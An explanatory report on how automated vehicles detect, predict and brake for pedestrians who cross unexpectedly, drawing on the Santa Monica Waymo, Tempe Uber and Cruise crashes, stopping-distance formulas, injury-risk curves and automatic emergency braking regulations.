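# How autonomous vehicles should respond to pedestrians who cross unexpectedly, and which external signals have been tested

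## Unexpected crossings and the parts of a vehicle's response

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, without needing a human driver. Driverless taxis with these systems operate in San Francisco, Dallas, the Los Angeles area and other American cities, on streets they share with pedestrians. Pedestrians sometimes enter the road where or when other road users do not expect them. The vehicle can then brake or steer away. It can also prepare by driving slowly where someone might appear, and communicate through its movement or an external signal. An external signal is a light, display, projection or sound meant for people outside the vehicle. Researchers often use "eHMI", short for "external human-machine interface", for all such signals.

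At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty driverless Jaguar taxi belonging to Waymo was driving north at 17 mph (27 km/h) in Santa Monica, California, past five cars queuing for a stop sign in the opposite lane. It had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car in the queue on the kerb side, walked towards its front and set off across the road. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and Waymo's own account, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), give the order of events but not when each one happened. The times below are therefore estimates from the published speeds and distances, assuming braking at 0.8 g, a hard stop on a dry road.

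- Two seconds before impact, the car leaves a 15 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 m) short of the point where it will hit the girl. The limit is now 25 mph. The queue stands between her and the car.
- One second before impact, she comes out at a fast pace between the car she arrived in and a Chevrolet Suburban, a tall SUV, that stands ahead of it. Waymo states that its system detected her as soon as she began to emerge.
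- Over roughly the last 0.6 seconds the car brakes from 17 mph to under 6, and covers about 3 metres in doing so.
- At impact, the girl meets the car near its right headlight. She came from its left, so she has already crossed most of its width.
- Within another half second the car is at a standstill. The girl falls, gets up and walks to the far kerb with minor injuries.

Waymo calculates that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both braked equally hard, the car hit her at 6 mph instead because its brakes took effect about a quarter of a second sooner. That matters a good deal to the child, because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, and at 6 mph it is less than a fifth of what it is at 14 mph. But the 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's own model, which assumes that the human driver was also travelling at 17 mph.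 The model doesn't test whether a careful person would have driven more slowly past a queue of cars outside a school. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened its own investigation, and its opening notice (NHTSA, 2026) listed other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the vicinity. All of these gave some warning before the girl appeared. In its March report, the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause.

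### From sensor to brake

Engineers usually describe what happens inside the vehicle as a chain of steps. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) take readings many times a second. Detection software picks out the readings that belong to a separate object, and classification labels the object as, for example, a pedestrian, cyclist, car or rubbish bin. The label matters because a child, unlike a bin, may move. Tracking then links the detections from one moment to the next to work out the object's speed and direction, since a single reading gives only its position.

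Prediction extends the track into the future. For people on foot, the main task is crossing prediction, which estimates the probability that a given pedestrian will enter the road within a stated time. *GLANCE-LT* (Vinkestijn and You, 2026) describes the usual research set-up, in which a model receives 16 frames of dashcam video, about half a second, and must predict, yes or no, whether the pedestrian will be crossing one or two seconds later. Planning software then compares the predicted paths of everyone nearby with the paths the vehicle could take, and picks a path and a speed. Finally, the brakes build up pressure and the tyres slow the car. Many recent systems merge several of these steps in one neural network, which makes the boundaries hard to find in the software, although the system still has to do the work of each step.

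The reaction latency is the total time these steps take, from the moment a pedestrian becomes visible to the moment the brakes take effect. The car continues at full speed during this time, and at 17 mph it travels about 76 centimetres every tenth of a second. Good prediction can offset this delay by letting the vehicle start to slow before the pedestrian has left the kerb. Vinkestijn and You argue that a vehicle needs two to four seconds of warning. They base this on a surprised human driver, who takes 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from speeds of 30 to 70 km/h with the braking that regulations require of new cars. An ADS with a shorter reaction latency would need somewhat less warning.

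External signals branch off the chain after planning, when the software has decided to give way and the vehicle can announce that decision as well as brake. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides these announcements into egocentric messages, which give the pedestrian an instruction ("Walk"), and allocentric ones, which describe what the vehicle is doing ("Braking"). Both kinds change what happens on the road only after the pedestrian has seen the signal, understood it and changed course, and the sensors have picked up the new movement. The girl in Santa Monica was running and would have had about one second to read a display. Any mistake made earlier in the chain also carries over to the signal, since a vehicle that has failed to detect someone cannot signal to that person that it will stop.

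### Four kinds of unexpected crossing

Different kinds of unexpected crossing make different parts of the vehicle's response harder. A crossing can be of more than one kind. The girl in Santa Monica, for example, crossed mid-block and came out from behind a car.

Ordinary crossing prediction requires a visible pedestrian, so it cannot anticipate someone who emerges from behind an obstacle. Engineers use the term occlusion when an obstacle hides a person from the sensors. Occlusion tests the car's planning first, then its reaction latency and brakes, because the speed at which the car approaches the obstacle determines how much the brakes can achieve. A planner can allow for a person the sensors have not detected, but only by slowing down for a great many parked cars with nobody behind them.

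When a pedestrian crosses mid-block in plain view, the sensors have the person in range for several seconds, so the vehicle's response depends on how its software interprets the readings. The best-known failure took place in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, a test vehicle controlled by a developmental automated driving system, with a safety driver on board, struck a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. Vinkestijn and You report that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but recognised the coming crash only 1.2 seconds before it. The 4.4-second delay arose somewhere after detection, in the steps that identify an object as a person on a collision course, so longer-range sensors would not have eliminated it.

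Even a system that classifies people correctly has trouble predicting who will cross, because several seconds beforehand, people who will cross move much like those who will not. Vinkestijn and You measured this in PIE, a set of dashcam recordings from Toronto. Four seconds before the event, 38% of the people who went on to cross were moving towards the road, compared with 30% of those who did not cross. Head position differed far more between the groups, with 73% of crossers and 37% of non-crossers having their heads turned to the road.

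Distracted pedestrians are hard to handle because someone absorbed in a phone or a conversation may step out without looking, and looking is the clearest early sign that a person intends to cross. Research reviewed by Ye and colleagues describes distracted pedestrians as slower to react, unsteady in their walk and less attentive to traffic. A prediction model that relies on head position could therefore rate such a person as unlikely to cross when caution is most needed. The Toronto figures give a rough idea of how many people such a model could miss, since about a quarter of those who crossed did not have their head turned to the road four seconds earlier, though some of them will have looked later. Distraction also makes any visual signal less effective, so the vehicle has to rely more on braking.

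The remaining kind begins with a crossing that looks normal. The vehicle has detected the pedestrian, perhaps slowed, and planned to proceed once the way is clear; then the person turns back, drops something or falls. This tests how fast tracking registers the change and whether planning left any margin for it. A person lying on the road also has a different outline from a person walking, which can make them harder to classify. In late August 2026, a two-year-old fell on a crossing in the Noe Valley district of San Francisco as a Waymo taxi approached. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the car stopped within 13 feet (4 m) of her. Her father says the car nearly ran her over, and Waymo says it would not have hit her. The distance alone doesn't show who is right, because 4 m is ample for a car that was already creeping forward but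 very little for one that had braked from 25 mph.

Sometimes a pedestrian's path changes without the pedestrian deciding to change it. In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A vehicle could not have predicted this from his gaze or gait.

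### Driver assistance and driverless systems

Many human-driven cars can also brake for pedestrians using automatic emergency braking (AEB), which acts without the driver when it detects an imminent collision. The standard classification does not count AEB as any degree of self-driving.

That classification comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its six levels depend on who is expected to have which role in the driving, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control therefore still has the role of driver, despite neglecting it. The examples below come from the organisation's plain-language chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021).

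| Level | Who is driving | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human | AEB, blind spot warning, lane departure warning |
| 1 | The human, with help in steering or in speed | Lane centring or adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | The human, with help in both at once | Lane centring and adaptive cruise control together |
| 3 | The ADS, though a human must take over on request | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4 | The ADS, within set areas or conditions | Local driverless taxi |
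| 5 | The ADS, everywhere and in all conditions | None in the chart beyond "same as level 4" |

AEB is classed as a level 0 feature, which means the human is still driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016) explains that this is because AEB acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. From level 3 upwards, avoiding crashes is part of the ADS's own task.

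For a pedestrian, automatic emergency braking (AEB) and an automated driving system (ADS) differ mostly in the seconds before an emergency. With AEB, a human driver has already chosen the speed, noticed the school and judged whether a child at the kerb looks likely to run, and the system brakes as a last resort if the driver gets it wrong. An ADS has to do all of this itself, and at level 4 nobody in the vehicle will correct it. Remote staff cannot correct it in time either. After the Santa Monica crash, a Waymo agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, but the NTSB defines such remote assistance as information or advice, which would come too late when a child is one second away.

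Results for automatic emergency braking do not transfer directly to driverless cars. Vinkestijn and You cite a finding that emergency braking lowered pedestrian crashes by 27% in real traffic, though not on roads with speed limits above 50 mph. That figure measures the benefit of adding last-moment braking to a car with a human driver. An automated driving system replaces the driver, and might brake better than any human in the final second but be worse at anticipating the need to brake.

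### Pedestrians among the world's road deaths

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) announcement *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). It reports that more than half of all road deaths are of people walking, cycling or riding motorcycles, but does not give the number of pedestrians. The latest worldwide breakdown is for 2021 and comes from the WHO's 2023 status report, which the United Nations' *Improving global road safety* (2026) still treats as the most comprehensive evidence available. That year 274,000 pedestrians died, 23% of the total, according to a summary by PAHO, the WHO's office for the Americas, titled *Despite notable progress, road safety remains urgent global issue*. Ye and colleagues cite the same report for a share of 21%, but 274,000 out of 1.19 million deaths is 23%. If that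 share has held since, about 267,000 pedestrians died in 2025.

Between 2010 and 2021, pedestrian deaths rose by 3% while total road deaths fell by 5%. The pedestrian deaths include people who crossed correctly and in full view, so their total is an upper limit on how many deaths better handling of unexpected crossings could prevent. Driverless taxis could prevent only a small share of these deaths for now, because 92% of road deaths happen in low- and middle-income countries.

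### Avoiding a collision and announcing an intention

Researchers study how automated vehicles can avoid hitting pedestrians and how they can show pedestrians what they will do. To study collision avoidance, they count collisions or compare impact speeds and stopping distances. To study communication, they record how soon people start to cross, where they look, whether they understand a message and how safe they feel. Ye and colleagues name better traffic efficiency and a stronger sense of safety as the potential benefits of external signals. Both are worthwhile, but a vehicle could provide them without preventing any injuries.

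Avoiding a collision and communicating with the pedestrian sometimes overlap. A car that slows early and visibly both protects pedestrians and informs them. A signal might keep someone on the kerb who would otherwise have stepped out, and a misleading one might draw someone into the path of a car in the next lane. The Santa Monica case, though, was almost entirely about avoiding the collision, because there was no time for the girl and the car to signal to each other. At the other extreme, a person waiting at the kerb in front of a driverless taxi that has already stopped is in no danger from the taxi but may still not know whether to cross.

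## How quickly a vehicle can stop, and when braking is not enough

A car that fails to stop for someone in its path was going too fast, braked too late, had too little grip or had too little room. Two short formulas show how these factors combine.

### Stopping distance and impact speed

Call the car's speed v, its reaction latency t and its deceleration under braking a. The car covers a distance of vt before the brakes take effect. The brakes then apply a steady force, which removes the same amount of energy in every metre. Because energy depends on the square of the speed, that square falls evenly, by 2a per metre, and reaches zero after v²/2a metres. The total stopping distance is therefore

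d = vt + v²/2a

If the gap s to the person is shorter than d, the car has only s − vt metres in which to brake, and it arrives with some speed left:

impact speed = √(v² − 2a(s − vt))

When vt alone exceeds s, the car reaches the person at full speed, before the brakes take effect.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when a person steps out 15 m ahead. Hard braking on a dry road decelerates the car at about 8 m/s². With a latency of 0.2 seconds before the brakes take effect, the car covers 2.8 m before braking and 12.1 m while braking, and stops 17 cm short of the person. With a latency of 1 second, which is quick for a human driver who did not expect to brake, the car travels 13.9 m before braking and hits the person at about 48 km/h. If the latency is 0.2 seconds but the road is wet and the car can decelerate at only 5 m/s², it hits the person at about 30 km/h.

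Another 0.15 seconds of latency would turn the first car's near miss into a collision at 20 km/h. Small delays matter this much because a braking car loses most of its speed near the end of its braking distance. Halfway through that distance, it still has 71% of its initial speed. Approach speed matters for the same reason. With the same quick reaction on the same dry road, a car that starts from 60 km/h is still doing 34 km/h at the 15 m mark.

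In a real stop, brake pressure takes time to build, and a steady build-up over 0.3 seconds adds about as much stopping distance as 0.15 seconds of extra latency. Braking also delays the car's arrival, which gives the pedestrian more time to move. The car on the wet road reaches the 15 m mark about 0.2 seconds later than it would have without braking. In that time, a walking person moves another 30 cm and a running one perhaps twice that, which is sometimes enough to clear the car's path.

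### How injury depends on impact speed

The most recent American estimate of how badly these speeds injure pedestrians comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. In *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, Monfort and Mueller (2024) analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit a pedestrian. Minor crashes often go unreported, so crash databases contain too large a share of severe ones. The researchers corrected for this by weighting the sample to match national figures, then fitted a curve that gives the probability of each outcome at each speed.

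The risk of death reaches 10% at 50 km/h, 25% at 59 km/h and 50% at 68 km/h. The risk of serious injury rises at much lower speeds, reaching 10% at 24 km/h and 50% at 49 km/h. The table applies the curve to the cases above. Its percentages are interpolated between the published points and are for an average adult and an average American vehicle.

| Approach speed, latency and road | Impact speed | Risk of death | Risk of serious injury or death |
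|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, 0.2 s, dry | None; stops 17 cm short | None | None |
| 50 km/h, 0.5 s, dry | 29 km/h | Under 1% | About 15% |
| 50 km/h, 0.2 s, wet | 30 km/h | About 1% | About 16% |
| 60 km/h, 0.2 s, dry | 34 km/h | About 1.5% | About 22% |
| 50 km/h, 1 s, dry | 48 km/h | About 7% | About 48% |

Braking can greatly reduce harm even when it doesn't prevent a collision. Cutting the latency from 1 second to half a second doesn't stop the vehicle from hitting the person in the road, but it reduces the risk of serious injury by about two thirds.

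Estimates of the risk of death at a given speed differ between studies. Monfort and Mueller compare their curve with an older American one, which puts the 10% risk of death at 39 km/h, and a German one, which puts it at 56 km/h. They attribute the difference between their curve and the German one largely to taller vehicles. In a collision at 56 km/h, the risk of serious injury is 52% for a vehicle with the bonnet height of a typical car and 91% for one as tall as a typical pickup, although the two risks are nearly the same at 24 km/h. The study excluded people under 16 because a bonnet that hits an adult's hip can hit a child's chest or head, so its percentages should not be used for a case like the one in Santa Monica.

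### What the rules require of emergency braking

Regulators have turned these relationships into tests for automatic emergency braking (AEB), and they differ in how much residual impact they tolerate.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), which applies to cars and light vans in the European Union, Japan and many other countries, specifies how AEB must perform if a vehicle has it. The regulation took effect in January 2020. Countries may also make AEB compulsory, as the Spanish text in the BOE, Spain's official gazette, states. The EU has done so in stages, and since July 2026 all new cars there have needed AEB that responds to pedestrians and cyclists.

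The original requirement allowed a car to hit a pedestrian at a higher speed than it could hit another car. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, describes a later amendment that lowered the pedestrian limit to match. Under the amended text, the system has to work between 20 and 60 km/h. On a dry road in daylight, a passenger car approaching at up to 40 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses at walking pace. From 60 km/h, it is still allowed to hit the pedestrian at 35 km/h. According to the American curve, more than one in five adults hit at that speed would be seriously injured.

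*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the online edition of the American federal rules (eCFR), requires a car to pass the following test runs without touching the mannequin and without any braking by the driver.

| What the mannequin does | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult walks out from the right at 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day; one version also in the dark |
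| Adult runs out from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child walks out at 5 km/h from behind two parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult stands still in the car's path | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult walks along the road, away from the car | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark |

The tests in darkness take place at no more than 0.2 lux, close to the light of a full moon, with the headlights first on low beam and then on high. All tests require clear air and a dry track with good grip, so the standard does not test braking on wet roads.

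Of these tests, the hidden-child test is the closest to an unexpected crossing. The parked cars stand at least 2.2 m to the side of the moving car's centreline. A child walking at 5 km/h takes about 1.6 seconds to cover that distance, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 22 m. Braking at 8 m/s² takes 12 m, which leaves the system 10 m, or about 0.7 seconds, to react, and this is achievable. If the child ran at 10 km/h, however, she would be in view for only 0.8 seconds, in which the car would travel 11 m. Because braking takes 12 m, even an instant reaction could not stop the car before it reached her, and only a lower approach speed would help.

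American carmakers do not yet have to meet the standard. NHTSA issued it in 2024 and expected it to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a history by three lawyers (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). The carmakers' association, Auto Innovators, called NHTSA's refusal to change it much "a disastrous decision" and sued in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

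Most manufacturers currently have until 1 September 2029 to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* to move the deadline to 1 September 2031. Despite that title, the extension is still a proposal, and the public has 60 days from its formal publication to comment. NHTSA justifies the delay with preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. In a statement quoted in Perez (2026), *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay "particularly confounding" when the same department is speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking.

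Nearly every new American car has some form of automatic emergency braking (AEB). Twenty manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit it to almost all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The dispute is about how well it has to work. Other countries are still introducing rules. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's draft *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) would require AEB for pedestrians and bicycles on new models from November 2027 and on all new vehicles a year later.

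### What AEB has achieved on real roads

Track tests use a mannequin that moves at a fixed speed towards a fixed point. The best evidence on real pedestrians is the study summarised in IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), which found the 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes cited earlier. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS examined nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes involving cars from model years 2017 to 2020. Many models offered pedestrian AEB as an option, so she could compare otherwise identical cars with and without it. She adjusted for headlight quality and for drivers' age and sex. The reduction was slightly larger, at 30%, for crashes that caused injury.

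Police records for about 650 of the crashes gave more detail. AEB lowered the odds of a pedestrian crash by 32% on roads with limits of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, and by 34% where the limit was 30 or 35 mph. It made no difference on roads with limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or higher, while the car was turning, or at night on roads without street lights.

The result for fast roads fits the formulas. Time to collision is the number of seconds left before impact if neither party changes speed or direction. On a dry road, a car whose brakes take effect at a time to collision of 1 second stops in time from 50 km/h, but from 80 km/h it hits the pedestrian at 42 km/h. To avoid that crash, the system would have to start braking much earlier. Cicchino's measure also counts a collision at 42 km/h the same as one at 80 km/h, so AEB might have made crashes on fast roads less severe without reducing their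 number. A modest benefit would also be easy to miss, because splitting 650 crashes into so many groups leaves few in each.

A reduction of about a quarter is a large effect for a single piece of equipment, and this is stronger evidence than any track test can give. But about three quarters of the crashes still happened, even though the cars could brake faster than their drivers could.

### False alarms and the car behind

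Earlier braking would prevent more of these crashes, but it would also make the car brake for more people who were not going to step out. If one in every thousand pedestrians near the kerb stepped out, a system that braked for all of those and for just 1% of the others would brake needlessly about ten times for every time it was right. Designers can lower that ratio by having the system wait for clearer evidence, but the car would then brake later.

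AEB must keep false alarms to a level that drivers will tolerate. UNECE warns in the regulation that unnecessary braking could lead drivers to switch the system off. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* lists a 2021 amendment that revised how authorities assess a system's resistance to false reactions. The American standard has two tests for false braking, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. The system must not add 0.25 g or more to the car's deceleration in either test. According to the test descriptions in the eCFR, neither test involves a pedestrian, so a car could pass both and still brake hard for everyone who waits at a kerb. The standard therefore tests whether a system misses pedestrians far more thoroughly than whether it brakes for them unnecessarily. NHTSA is now asking for data on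 false braking and its dangers.

The main danger of braking hard is being hit from behind. Two cars that brake equally hard from the same speed need the same distance to stop, but the second starts braking later. To avoid a collision, the gap between them must be at least the second car's speed multiplied by its driver's reaction time. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs a gap of 21 m. If that driver is only 1 second (14 m) behind and both cars brake at 8 m/s², the second car will hit the first at 38 km/h.

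In Denver in late August 2026, a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo taxi that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. The driver received a citation for following too closely, as Metzger reported in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026). The citation settles legal fault, but not whether the taxi could have yielded in a way that gave the driver behind a better chance of avoiding the crash, which would depend on how early and how hard it braked.

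If the car in front slows at 4 m/s² instead of 8, the same inattentive follower, still 1 second behind, can stop without touching it. The car in front then needs 24 m to stop, twice as much as before, so it can brake this gently only if it noticed the pedestrian earlier or was travelling more slowly. When a person is already in the road 15 m ahead, a vehicle should brake as hard as it can whatever is behind it, because seat belts, head restraints and crumple zones protect the people in both cars and the pedestrian has no such protection. This argument is weaker when the follower is a motorcyclist, and it does not justify hard braking for a pedestrian who was standing still.

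### Braking in lane or swerving

A car that cannot stop in time may still be able to steer around the pedestrian. A car travelling at speed v that accelerates sideways at a steady rate b takes √(2y/b) seconds to move y metres to the side, and travels v√(2y/b) metres forward in that time. This forward distance grows in proportion to speed, whereas braking distance grows with the square of speed. Moving 2 m sideways at 5 m/s² takes 0.9 seconds at any speed. The table compares the two distances without latency, which is the same for both.

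| Speed | Distance to stop at 8 m/s² | Distance to move 2 m sideways at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.3 m | 7.5 m |
| 50 km/h | 12.1 m | 12.4 m |
| 80 km/h | 30.9 m | 19.9 m |

Swerving therefore has no advantage over braking on a dry city street, but on a fast road it can avoid a collision when braking no longer can. A wet road lowers the speed at which this happens. In the wet example above, the car hits the person at 30 km/h if it brakes, but a 2 m swerve would need about 15 m including the latency, which is exactly the distance available.

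AEB is also hard to time because a driver can sometimes steer round a pedestrian after it is too late to stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152* lists papers from May 2018 on the "last point to brake" and the "last point to steer", which experts submitted while drafting the regulation. At 80 km/h, the last point to steer comes about half a second after the last point to brake. If the system brakes at the last point to brake, it will brake unnecessarily for some drivers who were about to steer. If it waits until the last point to steer has passed, it will brake too late to avoid hitting a pedestrian whom the driver has not seen.

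Braking lowers the impact speed whatever the pedestrian does next, while a swerve works only if the pedestrian moves as predicted. This is true even for an automated driving system (ADS), which could swerve more safely than a startled human because its sensors cover the neighbouring lanes and it does not have to guess what a driver intends. Someone who walks on at normal pace covers more than a metre in 0.9 seconds, and someone who sees the car may stop or jump back. The tyres also have limited grip to share between steering and braking. If they can manage 8 m/s² in total, a car that uses 5 for steering has about 6 left for braking, so a swerve that fails will usually end in a faster collision than braking alone.

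A swerve can also hit somebody else. In June 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, an expert group appointed by the transport minister, published rules that place human life above property and animals, so a car may scrape a parked van to avoid a person. The rules forbid choosing between people by age, sex or physical condition, and forbid setting one victim off against another. Nor may the parties who create traffic risks sacrifice people who have no part in creating them. On this view, a car may not drive onto a pavement and into a bystander to save its own passengers or a pedestrian who has stepped into the road.

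The commission accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but held that engineers cannot reduce genuine dilemmas between one life and another to a fixed rule. This leaves the more common cases open, because they involve probabilities. For example, a vehicle may be almost certain to hit a pedestrian at 30 km/h if it brakes, but have a 2% chance of hitting a cyclist if it moves over. Hard braking also endangers the driver behind, so a complete ban on endangering third parties cannot be the answer. However, that driver has a duty to keep enough distance, while the cyclist in the next lane has no duty to expect a car to come across. A reasonable reading is that the vehicle should brake first, and also steer only where its sensors show that the space is empty. Steering into empty space removes the ethical conflict, but the system must still be able to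 tell reliably that the space is empty.

### After contact

Some collisions will still happen, and what the vehicle does next can matter as much as how it braked. On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a junction in San Francisco against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver struck her. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi had time to slow only slightly before hitting her at about 19 mph (30 km/h). It stopped, then moved off with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) before stopping again. Firefighters had to lift the taxi to free her, and she survived with severe injuries.

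Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent, published in January 2024. The engineers found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car began pulling over to the edge of the road, as it was programmed to do. One of the side cameras had the woman's legs in view, but the system did not identify them as part of a person or track them. The car stopped the second time after a fault in the wheel-speed readings, and the system had not detected that someone was underneath. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have known that a collision of some kind had occurred and would have investigated before driving on.

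After any contact that could have involved a pedestrian, the vehicle should stay still until a human, at the scene or with a clear camera view, has established where the person is. It should do the same whenever someone it was tracking close to its bumper disappears from view at the moment of an impact. Pulling over is sensible after many crashes, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another collision or hold up an ambulance. But a taxi that wrongly moves may crush a person, which is much worse than blocking a lane for some minutes. Even a short movement to take a wheel off someone's leg should be left to rescuers, because they can see the leg.

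In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars so that they would stay put after a crash of this kind. California had already suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not made clear to officials that the car had dragged the woman. The same sequence, in which one vehicle throws a person into the path of another, occurred again in the Dallas crash of August 2026, so software should be designed to handle it even if it is rare.

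## Detecting a pedestrian in time

One of the Cruise taxi's cameras had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not register a person. A sensor can receive light or an echo from a pedestrian well before the software establishes that someone is there. The delay depends on the sensors, the software and how much evidence the engineers require before the car acts.

### What each sensor measures

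A camera records the brightness and colour of light from each direction. This is enough to tell a child from a bin, but a single image does not measure distance, and at night the camera depends on headlights and street lamps. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to measure the distance to every point the beam hits. It works in complete darkness and shows a nearby person's outline, but the points are farther apart on distant objects, and rain and fog scatter the beam.

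Radar times the echoes of radio waves. It works well in darkness and bad weather, and a shift in the echo's frequency shows how fast the gap to an object is closing. Its picture is much coarser than lidar's, though, and someone walking straight across the road has almost the same closing speed as a lamp post. Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm bodies give off. A person stands out on a cold night, but much less on a hot afternoon when the road is as warm as skin. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) cites work that combines thermal and ordinary images to detect pedestrians in low light.

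NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the sensors on Uber's test car in the Tempe crash. The car had one roof lidar with a range of over 100 m, eight radars that reached 180 m in a narrow beam or 65 m in a wide one, and eleven cameras. At its top test speed of 45 mph (72 km/h), the car would cover 100 m in about five seconds.

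Fusion combines the output of these sensors. Software can merge the readings before it looks for objects, so that a faint shape in an image and a few lidar points are together enough to detect a person. Or it can make a separate list of objects for each sensor and then match the lists. Separate lists are easier to check and still work if one sensor fails, but the software needs a rule for resolving conflicts between them. Uber's software gave priority to certain sensors and to the most recent observations.

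### From a detection to a moving person

A detector marks each likely object with a box, a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers choose a threshold, and the software discards every detection that scores below it. A higher threshold removes more false detections, but also more detections of real people. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss on images from 31 European cities. With no threshold, a small general-purpose detector called YOLOv12-S missed 6% of pedestrians. At a threshold of 0.5 it missed 31%, and at 0.75 it missed 62%. The loss was much smaller for Cascade R-CNN, the best of the eight detectors tested, which went only from 1% to 11%.

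Tracking software predicts where each object should be at the next reading, finds the detection that fits best and corrects its estimate of the object's position and velocity. Estimating velocity takes several readings because each measured position contains some error. If the error is typically 10 cm and a lidar measures ten times a second, a speed calculated from two successive positions would be off by about 1.4 m/s. That is normal walking pace, so the software could not tell a walking person from a standing one. Using positions half a second apart would reduce the error to about 0.3 m/s.

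Every stage adds to the reaction latency. If a person appears just after the lidar beam has swept past, up to 0.1 seconds pass before the next sweep. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second can add as much as 0.03 seconds. The detector then needs time to compute, fusion may have to wait for the slowest sensor, and the planner may update its plan only at fixed intervals.

Waiting to confirm a detection can add more delay than any of these. Suppose the software accepts an object only after detecting it in three successive lidar sweeps. If false detections occur at random in one sweep out of a thousand, three in a row occur once in a billion. But the rule delays braking more for people who are harder to detect. If the system detects a person in 80% of sweeps, the rule adds 0.35 seconds on average, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 5 m. At a detection rate of 50%, it adds 1.2 seconds,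 or nearly 17 m.

Detection errors are not purely random from frame to frame. A life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus can cause a false detection in every frame, and a pedestrian in a dark coat against a dark hedge can be missed in every frame. Requiring confirmation across several frames therefore removes brief errors but not persistent ones. A car can avoid some of the delay this causes by slowing gently at the first detection and braking hard only after confirmation, which barely inconveniences its passengers if nobody is there.

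### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo SUV, was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) along a road with working street lights. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct how the software classified her and the path it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
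|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency |

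Radar detected the woman from about 350 feet (107 m), although she becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact. Each time the software changed her label, it discarded the record of where she had been. That record alone would have shown that she was crossing, because at a normal walking pace she would have moved about 4 m sideways in the three seconds after the first detection, which is more than the width of a typical lane.

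The label "other" made this worse because the software treated unidentified objects as stationary. When the system cannot identify an object, there is more reason to allow for movement.

Uber's software also did not treat crossing as a likely goal for pedestrians outside crosswalks. It could still predict a mid-block crossing from someone's observed speed, but only while it continuously classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they encountered people crossing mid-block, so the designers had left out a behaviour the company already knew about.

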